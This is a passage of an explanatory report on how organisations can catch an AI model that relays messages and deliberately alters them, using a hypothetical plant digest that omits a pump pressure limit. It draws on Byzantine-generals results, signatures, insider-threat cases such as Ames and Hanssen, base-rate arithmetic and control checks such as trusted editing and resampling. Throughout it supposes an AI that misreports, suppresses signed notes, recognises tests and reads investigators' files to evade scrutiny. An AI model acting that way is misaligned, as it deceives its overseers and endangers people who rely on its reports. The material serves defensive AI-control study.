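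Anthropic's control runs suggest a direct test. Researchers could give a model the same notes to summarize under two sets of instructions, only one of which gives it a reason to keep the pump running. They could then measure how much more often the summaries omit the pressure limit under those instructions. The comparison is necessary because honest summaries also lose caveats, so a missing limit would prove little by itself.

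## Proving that a message was not changed

When a plant manager learns that a pressure limit is missing from the digest, the engineer may insist that the limit was in the note, while the model reports that it was not. The manager has seen only the digest and has to decide which of them to believe. Computer scientists have worked out when a group that passes messages can settle such a dispute.

### Three generals and one traitor

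*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals camped with their army around an enemy city. They can communicate only by messenger, and some of them may be traitors. The scenario is an analogy for computer systems. For example, a faulty radar can send different readings to two processors, which will then reach different answers even if both work perfectly.

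In the simplest version, a commander orders the lieutenants either to attack or to retreat, and the lieutenants tell one another what they heard. The procedure must ensure that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they obey the order the commander gave. The messages are unsigned, so a lieutenant can misreport the order to the others.

Suppose there are two lieutenants, Irene and Leo, and one of the three generals is a traitor. Irene is loyal. The commander tells her to attack, but Leo tells her that his order was to retreat. Two different situations could explain this:

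- The commander is loyal and ordered both lieutenants to attack. Leo is the traitor and is lying about his order.
- The commander is the traitor and gave the lieutenants different orders. Leo is loyal and is telling the truth.

Irene has heard the same things in both situations, so she must act the same way in both. In the first she must attack, because a loyal commander told her to. So any rule that works must have her obey the commander whenever Leo contradicts the order. By the same reasoning, Leo must obey the commander whenever Irene contradicts the order. But then in the second situation Irene attacks and Leo retreats, which breaks the first condition. More messages do not help, because a traitor who lies consistently can keep both stories equally plausible.

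Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments like this one have misled people in their field, and refer readers to a rigorous proof that they had published two years earlier. (According to Lamport's note on *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, the main reason for writing the 1982 paper was to give the problem its new name.)

Adding a fourth general solves the problem. If Zoe joins as a third lieutenant, each lieutenant can tell the other two what the commander said and then follow the majority of the three orders. If a loyal commander orders an attack and Leo lies about it, Irene counts two orders to attack and one to retreat, so she attacks. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and count the same three orders, so they reach the same decision.

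In general, a group using unsigned messages needs at least 3*m* + 1 members to tolerate *m* traitors. If six generals could tolerate two traitors, then three generals could tolerate one, because each of the three could play the parts of two of the six, and a single traitor would control only two parts. Three generals cannot tolerate one traitor, so two traitors require at least seven generals, and three require at least ten.

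In this count, copies of one model that all go wrong together are several traitors, not one.

With signatures, the loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are, provided that the loyal ones can reach one another without going through a traitor. Lamport and colleagues assume that nobody can forge a loyal general's signature, and that anyone can check a signature and detect a change to a signed order. If the commander is loyal, Leo can no longer claim to have received an order to retreat, because he has no signed order to show. If the commander is the traitor, Irene and Leo can show each other two conflicting orders with the same signature. They then know who the traitor is and can follow a rule agreed in advance, such as retreating.

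The manager at the pump plant could settle the dispute the same way. If the engineer can produce a signed note containing the pressure limit, and the manager knows that it is the note the model received, the model's account is false.

### Hashes and signatures

A digital signature depends on the words of the message, unlike a handwritten one, which does not protect the text above it from later additions. To make a digital signature, a computer first calculates a hash of the message, which is a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same hash, and a changed text should give a different one.

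Suppose the engineer writes "Keep the pump below six bar". A crude hash would give each letter a number, from 1 for A to 26 for Z, and add them up. The engineer's message comes to 266. If a relay changes "six" to "ten", the total falls to 253, and anyone who knows the correct total will notice. But the relay can look for other wording that also comes to 266, such as "Leave the pump under ten bar".

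Designers of real hash functions try to make that search hopeless. For SHA-256, a common one, the number of possible results has 78 digits, and changing one word of a message gives a completely different result. An article on the Agentic AI Foundation's website links to an interactive figure on another site, where readers can edit a text and watch its SHA-256 hash change.

A hash alone does not stop a dishonest relay. If the engineer sends the hash along with the note, the relay can change the note, calculate a new hash and send both. The engineer therefore needs to sign the hash, which requires two long numbers called keys. The engineer keeps one key secret and publishes the other. The engineer's software uses the secret key and the hash to produce a signature, and the manager's software uses the public key to check that the signature matches the text. If the relay changes "six" to "ten",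 the old signature no longer matches, and the relay cannot make a new one without the secret key. The same check would have exposed the four words that Clinesmith added to the liaison's email, if she had signed it.

The manager also has to know which public key belongs to the engineer. A relay that supplies both the note and the key can sign a false note and pass off its own key as the engineer's.

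### Why checks along the way are not enough

A message usually passes through several computers, and each could check what it received from the one before, as the telegraph stations did. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) explains why such checks cannot replace a check between the sender and the final recipient.

Saltzer and colleagues' main example is copying a file from one computer to another. The first computer reads the file from its disk and sends it over the network in packets. The second computer reassembles the packets and writes the file to its own disk. Even if the network delivers every packet perfectly, the copy may be wrong because a disk misread the file or a program garbled it. Saltzer and colleagues therefore have the second computer read the copy back from its disk and calculate a checksum, a simpler relative of a hash. The first computer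 compares this with the original's checksum and sends the file again if they differ.

This final check also catches the network's errors, so the network's own checks are not needed for correctness, though they can still save time. If a network loses one packet in a hundred, a file of a hundred packets will arrive complete only about 37% of the time, and resending the whole file after each failure would waste time.

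MIT once had several local networks joined by computers called gateways, and the system checked every packet on each hop from one gateway to the next. Programmers assumed that this made transmission reliable, but the checks did not protect data while it sat inside a gateway. One gateway had a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. Many source files of an operating system passed through it repeatedly, and some were corrupt by the time anyone noticed. Their owners had to compare them by hand with old listings.

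The faulty gateway damaged data between the checks, as a relay that alters messages would. The damage was accidental, which is the kind Saltzer and colleagues mostly discuss. According to the blog post *The End-to-End Principle in System Design*, Clark returned to the subject in 2000 to consider an internet whose users might not wish one another well. If a relay is dishonest, the sender and recipient need a signature, because the relay could alter the message and replace a checksum to match.

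Saltzer and colleagues also warn that identifying the ends takes care. For the pump note, the ends are the engineer and the manager, not the software they use. If the manager's AI assistant checks the engineer's signature and puts the word "verified" beside its own summary, the manager is still relying on the assistant. A separate program has to check the signature and show the manager the text it checked.

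### What a valid signature leaves open

A relay that cannot change a signed note can still discard it. Lamport and colleagues show that no method can guarantee delivery if every route from the commander to a lieutenant runs through traitors. A manager who hears from engineers only through a digest has just one route, so a misaligned AI that writes the digest can keep a signed note from reaching the manager.

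Numbering the notes helps, since a manager who receives notes 14 and 16 will know that 15 is missing. But if the latest note is missing, there is no gap in the numbers, and the manager will notice only if they expected a note by a certain time. They can expect one from an engineer who writes every day, even to report that nothing has changed, but not from one who writes only when something is wrong.

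A relay can also deliver a note late, or deliver an old one as if it were new. If the engineer signed "the pump is safe to run" in March, the signature will still be valid in June. The engineer can guard against this by including a date and a number in the text before signing. Lamport and colleagues recommend numbering messages for this reason, so that no general signs the same message twice.

Signing a statement does not make it true. The signature will still be valid if the engineer is lying or has misread the gauge. A treacherous commander can also sign two conflicting orders, and the lieutenants can discover the deception only by comparing the signed orders.

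The most serious gap arises when the assistant relaying a message also holds the signing key. An organisation might well allow this, because an assistant that sends messages on the engineer's behalf needs some way to sign them. The assistant could then change "six" to "ten" and give the altered message a valid signature. Some software already signs altered text for ordinary reasons. AG2, a toolkit for building AI agents, can publish a signed description of an agent and modify it for each request. AG2's *Card signing* explains that a modification would normally invalidate the signature, so the software signs the new version. This is harmless when the software's owner also wrote the description. The key for the engineer's notes should be kept where the assistant cannot use it until the engineer has seen the final text.

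### When the relay has to write new text

An author's signature cannot show that a summary is faithful to the original. A signature matches one exact text, and a model that summarises an engineer's notes has to write new text. The engineer's signature would therefore fail on an accurate summary as well as a false one, and on any translation. Some signing systems first convert a text to a standard form, so that differences in spacing or in the order of items do not matter, but no such form exists for differently worded sentences that mean the same thing.

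The engineer could read the digest and sign it, but with forty authors for each digest, this could easily take more time than the digest saves. The model could also sign its own digest. The signature would show which system produced the text and that nobody had changed it since, but not that the digest was faithful to the notes.

A more practical solution is to attach the signed originals. A manager who is about to raise the pressure can open the note about that pump without reading the other thirty-nine, and software can confirm that the note is the engineer's. But if the digest omits a pressure limit, the manager has little reason to open the note, so the plant would need a rule that nobody changes a pump's pressure without reading the original. A person or a machine would still have to compare the rest of the digest with the notes to decide whether it is faithful.

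Authors can make a digest easier to check by signing a short line, such as "Keep the pump below six bar", for the relay to copy into it word for word. Software can verify the signature on an exact copy without interpreting the text. If the software requires one signed line from every note, it can also detect when the relay leaves one out. The relay could still surround the line with misleading text.

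Sometimes the recipient is not allowed to see the original. For example, an intelligence agency may summarise a cable partly to hide its source. The agency can record the cable's hash with the summary and restrict access to the cable. An inspector with the right clearance can later use the hash to confirm that the cable on file is the one the agency hashed.

In July 2026, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, used a model to relay what people had said at a meeting on AI agents. One of the chairs had Claude Opus 4.8 compile draft minutes from the note-takers' records, the chat transcript and the slides. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) carry a notice that speakers' names are provisional and should be checked against the recording, and the chairs invited participants to correct the draft.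 People whose words the model had changed could therefore see the delivered version, which people who send messages through a relay seldom can.

### Standards for AI agents

The meeting was about whether the IETF should develop standards for communication between agents. In a show of hands, 154 people favoured forming a working group and 51 opposed it, but 124 rejected the proposed initial scope and 38 supported it. One participant, Mark Nottingham, asked why building the proposed features into the protocol would be better than managing them at the endpoints. Saltzer and colleagues had raised much the same question about networks in 1984.

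Other work on signatures for agents is further along. In May 2025 the internet company Cloudflare proposed that automated programs sign the requests they send to websites, according to the explainer *web-bot-auth*, and an IETF working group took up the idea. In the group's September 2026 draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), an agent's provider publishes its public keys at a web address. A valid signature shows that someone holding one of those keys signed the relevant parts of the request. It does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request.

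An agent does not have to sign the body of a request, which is where the text of a message would usually be. Meunier and Major explain that most automated traffic only fetches pages, and that a compulsory hash of the body would force agents to hold all of it in memory before sending it. If an agent signs only the required parts, anyone who observes the request can reuse the signature with a different body at the same site until the signature expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours, and Cloudflare recommends about a minute. An organisation that wants to protect the message itself would have to require agents to add a hash of the body and sign it.

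Under another rule in the draft, a program that changes something covered by an earlier signature must not include that signature in its own. It signs the new version separately and leaves the earlier signature untouched. This rule would suit a digest. At the pump plant, the engineer's signature would stay with the note and the model's would go on the digest, so nobody could confuse the two.

Version 1.0 of A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, allows developers to sign "agent cards", which describe an agent. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* explains that signing is optional and that software receiving a signed card should check it. A signed card would protect the description of the digest model but not the digests the model writes.

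The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is looking at agents inside organisations. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked how agents could keep tamper-proof logs of their actions and intent, and how to connect each action to the person who authorised it. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). Two industry coalitions, whose comments appear in Kotz's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, wanted durable logs and a clear distinction between what a person intended and what the agent did.

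NIST has not yet turned this into finished guidance. It published Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) in October, and its project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still includes a request for comments. (The page uses "SI", for "super intelligence", in place of "AI".) The project may also leave out many relays, because its proposed scope excludes retrieval-augmented generation. In that method, a model looks up documents and writes an answer from them, which is very similar to what a simple digest model does.

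Much of this work concerns which software is acting and with whose permission. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes answering those questions with existing standards instead of new protocols. But *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) points out that knowing which software made a request reveals very little about whether to allow it, and *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) makes a similar argument. The digest model would pass any check of its identity or permissions, because its access is legitimate.

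### Finding the decisions that relied on an altered message

Damage assessment means tracing the decisions that depended on an altered message. An organisation can do this properly only if it has kept the original messages.

Suppose the plant learns in June that its digest model has been dropping pressure limits since an update in March. An investigator compares every digest since the update with the engineers' notes and finds that 9 of 200 limits are missing. Delivery records show who received those nine digests, and work orders show that two of the recipients then raised a pump's pressure. One had called the engineer, so already knew the limit. The other ran a pump at eight bar for a week, so the plant needs to inspect that pump.

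Without the notes, the investigator could not tell whether the model dropped the pressure limit or the engineer never gave one, because the digest would look the same either way. The plant would have to treat every digest since March as suspect and perhaps inspect every pump.

The programmers at MIT could repair their files because they had listings that the faulty gateway had not corrupted. The plant should likewise save each note when the engineer sends it, before the model handles it, somewhere the model can read but not change. A hash stored separately would show whether anybody had edited the saved note, but it could not restore the text.

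The plant also needs to keep a copy of each digest as each recipient received it, in case the model sent people different versions. Asking the model to produce an old digest again can't replace these copies, because it may word the new one differently.

A false statement can spread beyond its first reader. The manager might repeat it in a weekly report, and head office might use that report to set the maintenance budget. If each document lists the documents it draws on, an investigator can follow the links forward from the altered digest. Booth and colleagues propose tracking the sources of an agent's prompts and data to help organisations decide what the agent may do. The same records could help an investigator find everything that a bad source had influenced.

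Delivery records do not prove that anyone relied on a message. Saltzer and colleagues similarly point out that a program on a computer network usually needs to know whether the other computer acted on a message, and that knowing it arrived is of little use. A manager may open a digest and ignore it, or mention it in a conversation that nobody records. The investigator will have to ask the people involved, some of whom may not remember where they learned something.

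It may also be hard to tell who was responsible for the model. At the IETF meeting, Naveed Ihsanullah pointed out that an agent's sessions end and its credentials expire, but auditors need to identify someone responsible for what the agent did. The plant should therefore record the person or department responsible for each digest and the version of the model that wrote it.

A complete archive of originals, with a record of who read each one, would be valuable to a spy. Flanagan also warns that detailed records of agents' activities can expose the agents' users, such as an employee whose agent is quietly looking for another job. Deleting originals early reduces these risks, but the FBI alteration came to light only after two years. A plant might safely delete a note about a pump once it has scrapped the pump, but an intelligence agency would need to keep a cable for as long as officials rely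 on any assessment that drew on it.

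## How insider-threat detection works and what it misses

An archive of notes and digests becomes useful once somebody suspects that a digest is wrong. Insider-threat programmes try to work out whom to suspect, and most of their methods date from when every insider was a person. Suppose for now that a human clerk writes the pump digest and deliberately leaves out the pressure limit.

### The parts of a programme

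Martin and Mercer divide protective measures into three groups. An organisation applies pre-trust measures before it gives someone access, and in-trust measures while that person has access. Foundations, such as governance and workplace culture, support both.

Vetting is the main pre-trust measure. The plant confirms the clerk's identity, looks for a criminal record, checks past jobs and qualifications, and may ask about large debts or links to hostile groups. For a model, Martin and Mercer suggest using the model card, a document that sets out a model's purpose and test results, as a kind of CV. The developer usually writes the card, so it deserves the same caution as any CV. They also imagine a body such as the UK AI Security Institute keeping records of models' wrongdoing, which would be the closest equivalent to a criminal record.

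The clerk should then receive only the access that the job requires, a rule that security specialists call least privilege. *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (Cappelli, Moore and Shimeall, 2005) pairs it with separation of duties, which divides a sensitive task between people. Access tends to grow because employees who change jobs often keep their old permissions. Martin and Mercer warn that a model might also persuade a manager to widen its access by claiming that it can't do its work otherwise. But least privilege does little to protect the digest, because the clerk needs no extra permission to leave out the limit.

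In-trust measures begin with activity monitoring. The plant's computers record who signed in, which files they opened and what they sent, and somebody reviews the records. Behavioural analytics software uses the same records to learn what each person normally does, and raises an alarm at anything unusual, such as a clerk opening hundreds of personnel files at three in the morning. Data-loss prevention tools scan for protected material leaving the organisation, for example in an email attachment or on a memory stick.

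People also notice things that software does not, so many organisations have a confidential channel for reporting a colleague who is behaving oddly. Finally, periodic review repeats some of the vetting. Pistillo and colleagues note that the US government now vets its cleared workforce continuously, and they want something similar for models. Graves argues that an agency should recheck a model when its training changes or when laboratories discover new ways for models to fail.

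Only the reporting channel has much chance of revealing the missing pressure limit, and only if a colleague happens to have read the engineer's note.

### One real alarm in a hundred

Suppose instead that the plant's parent company buys a detector for altered messages. The company's relays handle 1,000,000 messages a year and alter 100 of them. The detector catches 99% of the altered messages and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

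The detector therefore raises 99 true alarms. But it also raises false alarms on 1% of the 999,900 messages that relays left unaltered, which adds 9,999. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, are real.

The same calculation as a formula, known as Bayes' theorem, is:

P(altered, given an alarm) = (0.0001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0098

The 0.0001 is the base rate, the share of all messages that relays altered. People tend to ignore it and assume that an alarm from a "99% accurate" detector is 99% likely to be right. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) explains the mistake with a medical test that has the same error rates, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

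Catching more of the altered messages would hardly help, because a detector that caught all 100 would add only one true alarm. For half of the alarms to be real, the company would need to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000.

Axelsson reached a similar conclusion about software that looks for break-ins to computer networks. In Axelsson's example, a small office produces a million log records a day, and two intrusions affect ten records each. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that missed nothing could wrongly flag only one record in 100,000. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real. Several detectors that researchers had tested by 2000 had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high.

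People soon stop responding to alarms that are usually false. Axelsson cites studies of power stations and factories suggesting that most operators lose faith in a device when half of its alarms are wrong. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes a case at Y-12, a Tennessee site that stores enough enriched uranium for thousands of nuclear weapons. A new detection system there produced ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras for checking them had been broken for months. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters cut through four layers of fence, setting off several alarms, and had time to hammer on the wall of the uranium store before anyone investigated.

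Unlike those guards, the company with the message detector can settle most alarms by having someone read two short texts, provided it kept the originals. At five minutes each, 10,098 alarms would take about 840 hours, or 21 weeks of one person's time. That is a lot of work but feasible, whereas investigating 10,098 employees would not be.

Even a perfect detector of altered messages would not distinguish deliberate changes from accidental ones. Suppose relays deliberately alter 100 messages and accidentally alter 1% of another million. The detector correctly flags about 10,100 messages, of which about 1% were changed deliberately. The company has good reason to correct all of them, but it still doesn't know which ones point to an insider.

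Grouping the alarms by the assistant that relayed the message can help. Suppose 100 assistants handle 10,000 messages each, and the original detector, with its 1% false-alarm rate, checks them all. An honest assistant will set off about 100 alarms. If one assistant made all 100 alterations, it will set off about 198, far too many to be chance. But if one misaligned model runs all 100 assistants and each copy alters a single message, each will set off about 101. Such counts commonly vary by ten in either direction by chance, so no copy will stand out.

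### Data that leaves and data that changes

A data-loss tool might have helped stop or catch some famous spies. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) describes Ames carrying classified documents out of CIA offices in bags and envelopes. The agency had once searched people at random as they left, but stopped because the searches were inconvenient. Ames later copied files onto floppy disks, and modern software could block or record that copying.

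Some information leaves without triggering an alert. Ana Montes, the Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who spied for Cuba, avoided taking documents from the office. She memorised what she read and typed it up at home.

A digest without the pressure limit never leaves the plant, so a data-loss tool has no reason to stop it.

Some security tools do look for changes. A file-integrity monitor stores a hash of every file that should stay the same and raises an alarm if a file no longer matches its hash. It would catch a clerk who deleted the limit from the engineer's saved note, but not one who left the note alone and wrote a false digest, because the digest is a new file with no earlier version to match.

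Behavioural analytics might flag a relay whose behaviour changes. But this method needs a period of normal behaviour to learn from, and Axelsson warns that an attacker can gradually train such a system to accept illegitimate activity as ordinary. A digest model that has dropped inconvenient limits since its first day wouldn't need to do this, because the software will learn to treat those omissions as normal. A legitimate update to the model, meanwhile, could change the style of every digest at once and set off many false alarms.

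Physical security has the same difficulty with tampering. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of 120 types of seal that organisations use to show whether anyone has opened a container. The researchers defeated all 120 with materials from a hardware shop, in about five minutes on average, and the usual inspections would not have revealed the tampering.

Software would have to compare the meanings of the two texts to find the false digest, which data-loss tools don't do. This also brings back the base-rate problem, because software that compares meanings makes far more mistakes than software that matches hashes.

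### How the FBI found Ames, Hanssen and Montes

Ames began selling secrets to the KGB in April 1985, while working on counterintelligence for the CIA's Soviet operations. By the autumn of 1986 the agency knew it had lost a disastrous number of Soviet sources. In November 1989 a colleague reported that Ames seemed to be living beyond his means, but the inquiry repeatedly stalled. In 1991 a joint CIA and FBI team listed 198 employees who had access to the lost cases, and chose 29 to examine more closely. The following year, the team obtained Ames's bank records and matched many deposits to his meetings with a Soviet diplomat. The FBI then put him under surveillance, searched his rubbish and his house, and arrested him in February 1994.

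Robert Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence supervisor, went undetected much longer. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), he started spying for Moscow in November 1979, three years after joining the FBI, and continued intermittently until his arrest in February 2001, two months before he was due to retire. Graves writes that routine monitoring did not catch him. The FBI identified him only after it obtained evidence, some of it physical, from a Russian source.

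Montes spied throughout her sixteen years at the Defense Intelligence Agency. In 1996 a colleague who felt she might be under Cuban influence told a security officer there. The officer interviewed her, got nowhere and filed the matter away. Four years later he learned that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent in Washington, and he suggested Montes. The FBI investigated her and arrested her in September 2001.

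Colleagues' suspicions helped in two of these cases, but each search also depended on evidence from outside the spy's office. The CIA knew that the Soviet Union was arresting the agency's sources. The FBI had a Russian informant on Hanssen, and it knew that Cuba had an agent in Washington before it identified her.

A misaligned digest model might leave no such trail. If its unintended goal came from training, no foreign service is directing it, so no defector can hand over a file on it. The first outside evidence might come from a burst pump or from an engineer who happens to see the digest.

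### Signs with an innocent explanation

Ames earned less than $70,000 a year, paid $540,000 in cash for a house, and drove a Jaguar. His colleagues noticed, but he let them believe that his wife, Rosario, came from a rich Colombian family. When a security officer in Rome raised his spending and drinking with the senior CIA officer there, this story seems to have eased any concern about the money.

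The investigator who later looked into Ames's finances had good reason to find the story plausible. In 1988 he had examined another officer who spent far more than a CIA salary, and that money had come from a spouse's inheritance. The colleague who reported Ames knew that Rosario's family wasn't wealthy, but the agency did not check until July 1991. An officer in Bogotá then reported, on very limited information, that the family was prominent and financially stable. That autumn the investigators put the Ames inquiry on hold.

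Distractions also slowed the investigation. In January 1990 the Treasury Department sent the CIA records of three large cash transactions by Ames. The only investigator on the case left for a two-month training course that month, and nobody took over. When he came back, the agency gave him other leads to follow.

Models often drop caveats by mistake, so an altered message is even easier to explain innocently than Ames's house was. This makes a single deliberate change harder to recognise in a model than in a clerk.

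Repeated changes are easier to investigate. The CIA took almost three years to get from the colleague's tip to the bank records, but an investigator could rerun a month's notes through a copy of the digest model in an afternoon.

### Faith in vetting

Ames passed a polygraph, or lie-detector test, when he joined the CIA in 1962. He passed again in 1986 and 1991, while he was spying.

In a 1986 polygraph test, the CIA officer Aldrich Ames reacted to a question about whether a foreign service had tried to recruit him. He said that people in his job naturally worried about Soviet approaches, and the examiner accepted this. FBI specialists who reread the charts in 1993 saw signs of deception on that question and on others, although the FBI already suspected him.

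In 1991 the agency gave Ames a new background investigation and a polygraph. One colleague told the background investigators that it would be no surprise if Ames turned out to be a spy. The security officer who assessed their findings saw nothing in them relevant to counterintelligence. The polygraph examiner never saw the findings, because they reached the Office of Security on the day of the test and no rule required anyone to pass them on. When Ames passed a second session four days later, the investigators became less suspicious of him, even though the polygraph was weaker evidence than what they already had.

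Bunn and Sagan call the belief that vetting solves the insider problem "remarkably widespread". They doubt it because background checks often miss warning signs and because a trustworthy person can change or come under pressure later. In 2004, for example, thieves kidnapped the families of two managers at the Northern Bank in Belfast to make them help with a robbery. The bank required two managers to open the vault, but that precaution works only if at least one of them is free to refuse.

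An outsider can't coerce a model by threatening its family, but may be able to plant instructions in the text it reads. Vetting is in some ways less reliable for a model than for a person, because the result may not apply after the model's next update.

Tests are also unreliable if a model recognises them, and the same problem has occurred with human guards. Bunn and Sagan describe how managers of the security contractor at Y-12 told their guards, up to three weeks ahead, which buildings a mock attack would target. The guards earned "outstanding" scores and the exercises brought in $2.2 million in bonuses, but the scores were no evidence of how the guards would perform in a real attack. A model may be able to recognise a test from its contents, without a tip-off.

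Retesting a model at least takes little effort. A plant can test every new version on the same notes before using it, and can mix those notes with ordinary work so that the model has fewer clues that it is being tested.

### Authorised acts that look normal

The CIA and the FBI knew Ames was having lunch with a Soviet diplomat named Chuvakhin. His superiors had approved the meetings so that he could try to recruit Chuvakhin. Ames instead used the lunches to deliver secrets and collect between $20,000 and $50,000 at a time. He did the same in Rome with another diplomat, and his office assumed he was trying to develop a source.

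Hanssen was similarly open about some of his methods. The Los Angeles Times' *Blind Mole Hunters* (2003) reports that he used an FBI telephone line and answering machine to communicate with the Russians.

A careful supervisor could still have noticed something wrong in Ames's case. By July 1985, Ames had stopped filing the required reports on his lunches. The FBI asked the CIA about the missing reports two or three times, but neither agency pursued the matter. To avoid detection, Ames needed the lunches to be approved and the missing reports to be ignored.

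This blind spot is much worse for a model that relays messages. Ames had to do something extra at lunch, such as hand over a package, and an observer might have seen it. The digest model can file every report on time and do its harm through the work it was assigned.

### Colleagues who say nothing

One of Ames's subordinates in Rome suspected that he was hiding some of his meetings with the Soviet diplomat. She searched the office's records and concluded that she was right, but didn't tell any senior manager. Other colleagues noticed that he asked about cases unrelated to his job, but none of them put it on record.

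Bunn and Sagan give a more extreme example. In 2009 Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, shot and killed thirteen people at Fort Hood in Texas. For years he had defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues and superiors. But starting proceedings against an officer took a lot of work, some feared that disciplining a Muslim for his opinions would look discriminatory, and he was about to move to another base. All his formal evaluations were positive. Officers said a poor performer had been "packaged for export" when he was given good reviews so that another command would take him.

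The Justice Department's inspector general blamed Robert Hanssen's long success as a spy partly on the FBI's almost blind trust in its own agents (Anderson, 2003, *Probe faults FBI for failing to catch spy Robert Hanssen*).

People should find it easier to report a model than a colleague, because they won't ruin a friend's career or be accused of prejudice. They may still hesitate if the manager who chose the model would take the complaint personally, or if everyone has come to depend on the digest.

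But the digest model's readers will also have less to report, because they see only its digests, whereas Ames's colleagues saw him drunk at lunch and heard about his house. The engineers who wrote the notes are the most likely to spot a false line, so the plant could send each of them the line that summarises their note and ask them to report mistakes.

### Watching the investigators

Bunn and Sagan describe how Hanssen searched the FBI's database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him. He also avoided job moves that would have required a polygraph. Even after his arrest, agents could not immediately tell whether someone had read their sensitive computer files, according to Deseret News' *FBI faulted for not detecting spy earlier*.

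CIA investigators' fear of alerting Ames delayed their work. By the autumn of 1990 they wanted to give him a polygraph, but they waited until 1991, when his next routine test was due. Meanwhile he kept his access to secrets. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence criticised the agency for failing to restrict that access, and recommended that officials review a suspect's access as soon as suspicion arises.

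An organisation has much better options with a model than with a human insider. It can test a copy while the original keeps working, and nothing from the test carries over to the original. It can also send sensitive notes by another route without inventing an explanation to give the model.

This advantage disappears if the model can read the investigation's records. An assistant that summarises the security department's email would receive messages about itself in its normal work, without having to search for its own name as Hanssen did. Graves argues that monitoring works only to the extent that the subject cannot perform for it. The plant should therefore keep the case file, the test notes and the list of suspicious digests where the model cannot read them.

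### What the evidence rests on

Researchers have few records of real malicious insiders to study. Employers rarely publish their staff's emails and computer records, and because most staff are honest, a set of real records might contain only a handful of confirmed cases. Researchers have therefore trained many detectors on synthetic data.

The most ambitious tests of intrusion detectors up to 2000 were for the US defence research agency DARPA. Researchers inserted attacks into simulated traffic on a simulated network. The detectors did much worse on attacks they had not seen before. Their false-alarm rates did not rise, but Axelsson suspected in 2000 that this was because the ordinary traffic in the final test was too similar to the training data. Traffic in a real office is more varied, so the detectors might have raised many more false alarms there. Axelsson could not check, because export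 restrictions kept the data inside the United States.

Research on detecting insiders still relies heavily on synthetic records. A widely used collection from Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Division simulates the computer activity of a fictional organisation, including logins, emails, web browsing and the use of memory sticks, and adds a few invented insiders. The designers know exactly which employees are guilty, which is rarely true of real records, but a detector may score well by learning how the designers imagined an insider. Most of these insiders take data out of the organisation, so the collection is of little use for training or testing detectors to catch an AI that alters colleagues' messages as it relays them.

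Many other personnel-security practices also have only a limited basis in research, according to Martin and Mercer, who call the evidence on both human and AI insiders "flimsy". *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, which reviews 35 years of studies, is somewhat more positive. It reports that researchers now understand some kinds of insider threat better, though significant gaps remain, and argues for more attention to human behaviour and less reliance on technology alone.

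A warning sign that most saboteurs show can still be hard to use if many harmless employees show it too. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage in which 97% of the insiders had worried supervisors or colleagues beforehand. The study began with known saboteurs, so the figure doesn't show how many harmless employees had also worried someone. Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, ten of whom are saboteurs, and that one in ten of the others has caused concern. About 1,009 people would then show the warning sign, and 999 of them would be harmless.

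Nobody can study the insiders who escaped notice, so a detection programme based on the Ames case may be best at finding people as careless as he was.

An organisation that uses a model to relay messages can collect some better evidence itself. It could take several hundred digests that people have checked against the notes, remove a pressure limit from some of them, and count how many altered digests the detector catches and how many faithful ones it wrongly flags. The false-alarm rate would then come from the plant's real work rather than a simulated office. The detection rate would be less certain, because the test would include only the kinds of alteration that somebody had thought of.

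## Second readers, repeated requests and comparison of accounts

An organisation can protect people from altered messages by checking a relay's work before anyone acts on it, without first deciding whether the relay is an insider. In trusted editing, a more trusted party revises an untrusted party's output before anyone uses it. Resampling means requesting an output again, either to compare it with the first or to use it instead. In cross-agent verification, one agent checks another's statement against the source or a second account.

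People have long checked one another's work in similar ways:

| Human practice | Check it resembles | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Editorial review | Trusted editing | Does the text make sense to somebody else? |
| Two-person rule | Trusted editing | Could one person do this alone? |
| Asking a witness to repeat an account | Resampling | Does the account stay the same? |
| Separation of duties | Cross-agent verification | Could whoever made a change also hide it? |
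| Going back to the source | Cross-agent verification | Did the author say this? |

Going back to the source is the only check that directly tests whether a message is faithful. How much the other checks reveal depends largely on what the checker can see.

### What an editor can judge

Suppose an editor reads the plant's digest before the manager does and finds the line "pump can run until Friday". The line is clear and fits what the editor knows about the pump, so even a very careful editor would need the engineer's note to tell that it leaves out the six-bar limit. Comparing the line with the note would reveal the omission in seconds.

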